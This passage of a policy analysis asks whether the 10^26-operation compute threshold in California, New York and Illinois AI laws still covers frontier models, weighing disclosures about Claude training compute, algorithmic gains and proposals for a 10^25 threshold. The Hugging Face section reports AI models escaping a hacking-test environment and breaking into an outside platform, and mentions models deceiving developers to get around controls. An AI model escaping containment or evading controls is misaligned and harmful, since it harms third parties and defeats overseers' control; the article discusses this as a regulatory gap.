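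- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
- how simple it is to decide whether the law applies;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

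A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether the law will cover them, but it is less easy for outsiders to check. Capability tests such as the classified federal benchmarks of June 2026 would give developers little advance notice and would be hard for outsiders to check. These criteria probably favor keeping some compute threshold, but they give no reason to keep it at 10^26.

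The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. In August, the state page that tracks the review, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office must publish yearly reports that include any changes to the law it recommends. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the same from the state's emergency management agency by January 1, 2029. In all three states, changing the threshold would take a new law.

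## Does the line still catch the models it was meant for?

The official who explained the threshold in 2023 expected it to cover the next generation of leading models. By December 2026, it no longer reliably covered leading models. Anthropic said it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Researchers had disagreed in 2024 about how much such a change would matter.

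### The 2024 arguments

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, selecting models for officials to examine, and that tests of those models should then decide which safeguards they need. Like *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper favored compute because developers can estimate it before training and because a threshold spares small companies. It also argued that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets, and that the threshold would be hard to evade, since a developer who used less compute would generally get a weaker and less risky model.

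Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), concluding that thresholds fixed in law were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

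Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of danger, but it can still serve as a first filter if nearly all of the most dangerous models are above the line. They also expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and ability gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. So which side is right depends largely on whether the most capable models are still above 10^26.

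### Claude models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most direct evidence on December 4, 2026, when he said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to a Chinese news report on his statement, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of the models trained with less than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier, and some were well below that threshold.

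McCandlish gave no total for any model. If the typical total was 9 × 10^25, a small cut in the threshold would restore most of its coverage, but if it was 2 × 10^25, the cut would have to be large. The comparison with the legal threshold is probably fair, because LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which the state laws also count. Someone replying there guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of Claude Opus used less.

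If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. It must still publish a plan for catastrophic risks. But the law requires a release report only for a frontier model, so Anthropic could release a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report. A rival that kept all its models below 10^26 would have no duties as a frontier developer, even with billions of dollars in revenue. Legislators accepted this gap, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

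The disclosure also qualifies Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check compute. A cloud provider with usage records still can, but researchers with only public information may misestimate it badly. Inferring compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI sometimes does, is especially risky here because it assumes the usual relationship between compute and performance. It will tend to overestimate the compute of a developer with unusually efficient methods.

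### Better models without more training compute

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 4.4 × 10^24 in late 2026, a 23-fold reduction. At the slowest rate in the range, it would need about 1.7 × 10^25. The compute needed for skill at hacking or biology may not fall at the same rate. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

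Distillation also lowers the count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, and trains a smaller model on them with 5 × 10^25 operations. The smaller model benefits from the larger one's training, but its total doesn't include that training. The EU AI Act's explanatory text, which Heim and Koessler quote, suggests also counting the computing used to generate such data. Here that would add only about 2 × 10^24 operations, if the larger model has a trillion parameters and performs two operations per parameter for each token.

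The state laws do count reinforcement learning, but the operations it adds can greatly understate how much it improves a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run. Later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. But they also reported that improvements after the main run could be worth as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Counting the extra operations therefore captures only a small part of the gain. Even with an extra 14%, a model would pass 10^26 only if its main run had already used about 8.8 × 10^25.

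Finally, developers can use more computing when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this can change a model's risks without any additional training compute. This extra computing doesn't count toward the legal total, so a model below 10^26 operations might match one above it if the customer pays for more computing per answer.

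McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI development. For a single developer using the same methods, more training compute should produce a better model. Compute is a much less reliable way to compare models from different developers, or models trained three years apart, and a fixed legal threshold depends on both comparisons.

### The Hugging Face break-in

McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

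The public evidence points to other gaps in the law. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 makes loss of control over a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. OpenAI identified another gap. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require monitoring them for serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

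A lower compute threshold would fix neither problem. The models involved may also have been below 10^26, but their compute totals are not public. The EU's threshold is already ten times lower, yet the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the EU's duty to report such incidents and warns that they could go unreported there too.

California's Government Operations Agency addressed the wider problem in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November. The governor's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It lists recommendations for broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and development, and state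 power to order an emergency shutdown. The list doesn't include a lower compute threshold, so it gives little support to McCandlish's explanation of the break-in. The report also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" is meant literally, those standards would need no compute threshold, though the state would presumably still want some way to exempt small companies from the more expensive testing.

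### How many models are above each threshold?

A threshold can also cover too many models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25.

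In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), extrapolated the growth of training compute and how developers divide it among models of different sizes. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (both 90% ranges).

These forecasts assume that developers keep increasing training compute. Heim and Koessler put the historical growth rate at about fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, training compute would reach about 3.8 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, or 38 times the US threshold. Most of the year's Claude models, however, were below the threshold. One company's disclosure doesn't refute the trend, because the trend describes the largest training runs and other developers may have kept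 up with it. But the disclosure does contradict the simpler expectation that every leading developer's new models would be above 10^26 by now.

Epoch AI's forecast of 10 models by 2026 is hard to check while developers keep their compute totals secret. Counts based partly on benchmark scores may also be too high, for the same reason that outsiders overestimated Claude's compute.

### The dispute over 10^25

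When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. A federal bill it drafted, which leaked in October, also used 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he repeated the objection on November 30, arguing that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for the leading models, and that smaller firms would struggle more than large ones with compliance costs.

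On its own, a threshold of 10^25 would reach far beyond the leading developers. Performing that many operations takes about 6.9 million hours on the example chip used earlier, or about $10 million at $1.44 an hour. Many start-ups with venture funding could afford that.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 is less certain. Four days after Sacks repeated his objection, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations. Both could be right, since the largest models from other companies, or a few of Anthropic's own, may be near 10^27. Public data can't settle this without totals for individual models.

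McCandlish described the proposal as applying only to large developers, which addresses much of the objection about start-ups. If the law used California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, a start-up could spend $10 million on training and stay exempt. Sacks's word "eventually" is still partly justified, because more companies will pass a fixed dollar figure as the industry grows. The number covered would depend on how the law defines "large", and outsiders can often only roughly estimate private companies' revenue.

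McCandlish added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That suggests Anthropic isn't simply trying to regulate its rivals, but it doesn't resolve Sacks's point about competition, because a large company can have more models covered by a law than its smaller competitors do and still pay for compliance more easily.

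The burden also depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the leaked bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that keeps 10^26. Under the leaked bill, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. A start-up might prefer light duties at 10^25 to heavy ones at 10^26.

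### Other ways to decide which models to cover

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The main options compare as follows on the qualities that Heim and Koessler wanted in a first filter.

| Basis for coverage | Tracks what a model can do | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Spares small developers |
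|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 operations | Loosely, and less each year | Yes | With computing records | Mostly, but less as prices fall |
| Set relative to the largest training run | Loosely | Only if rivals disclose their totals | Only if rivals disclose their totals | Yes |
| Lowered as algorithms improve | Somewhat better | Yes, once officials set the number | With computing records | Less each year |
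| Capability tests | Best | No | If they have access to the model | No |
| Revenue or research spending | Poorly | Mostly | With audited accounts | Yes |

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But if the largest run used 10^27 operations, a threshold at one-tenth of that would be 10^26, and most of 2026's Claude models would still be exempt.

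Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would cover more of those models, but Heim and Koessler warn that the right direction isn't obvious. Regulators might raise it if they learned that models just above it were fairly harmless, or if falling costs brought in many small developers. "Effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, would track ability more closely. But it is much harder to measure, and officials would probably need details of training methods that developers keep secret.

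Developers could also measure pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it with other measurements to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures in response, but noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore reflect better algorithms in the first stage but miss much of what developers add later.

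Capability tests, such as the federal benchmarks of June 2026, can catch a dangerous model that used little compute, but they come too late to serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would therefore run them on models that a compute threshold has already selected. Safety duties that began only after test results came in would also have started too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the models escaped during a hacking test.

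Tests of a company's size select developers rather than models. A test based on research spending would have covered Anthropic however efficiently it trained Claude, and would also cover a start-up that spends heavily on research before it has any sales. Used alone, such a test would also cover a large company's harmless models.

A proposed California measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combined several of these approaches. It listed six measures of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending, and training above 10^26 operations. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the law would have covered a company only if it also controlled systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. This second condition would have exempted large companies whose systems fell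 below the threshold, but someone would have had to test the systems to find out whether the law applied.

Anthropic's proposal combines a test of company size with a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. This looks better than 10^26 alone for choosing which models to examine first, because large companies can afford the work and the lower threshold would probably cover many of the Claude models that 10^26 misses. The proposal would still exempt a small company that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars, and regulators would probably need a capability test to find that model.
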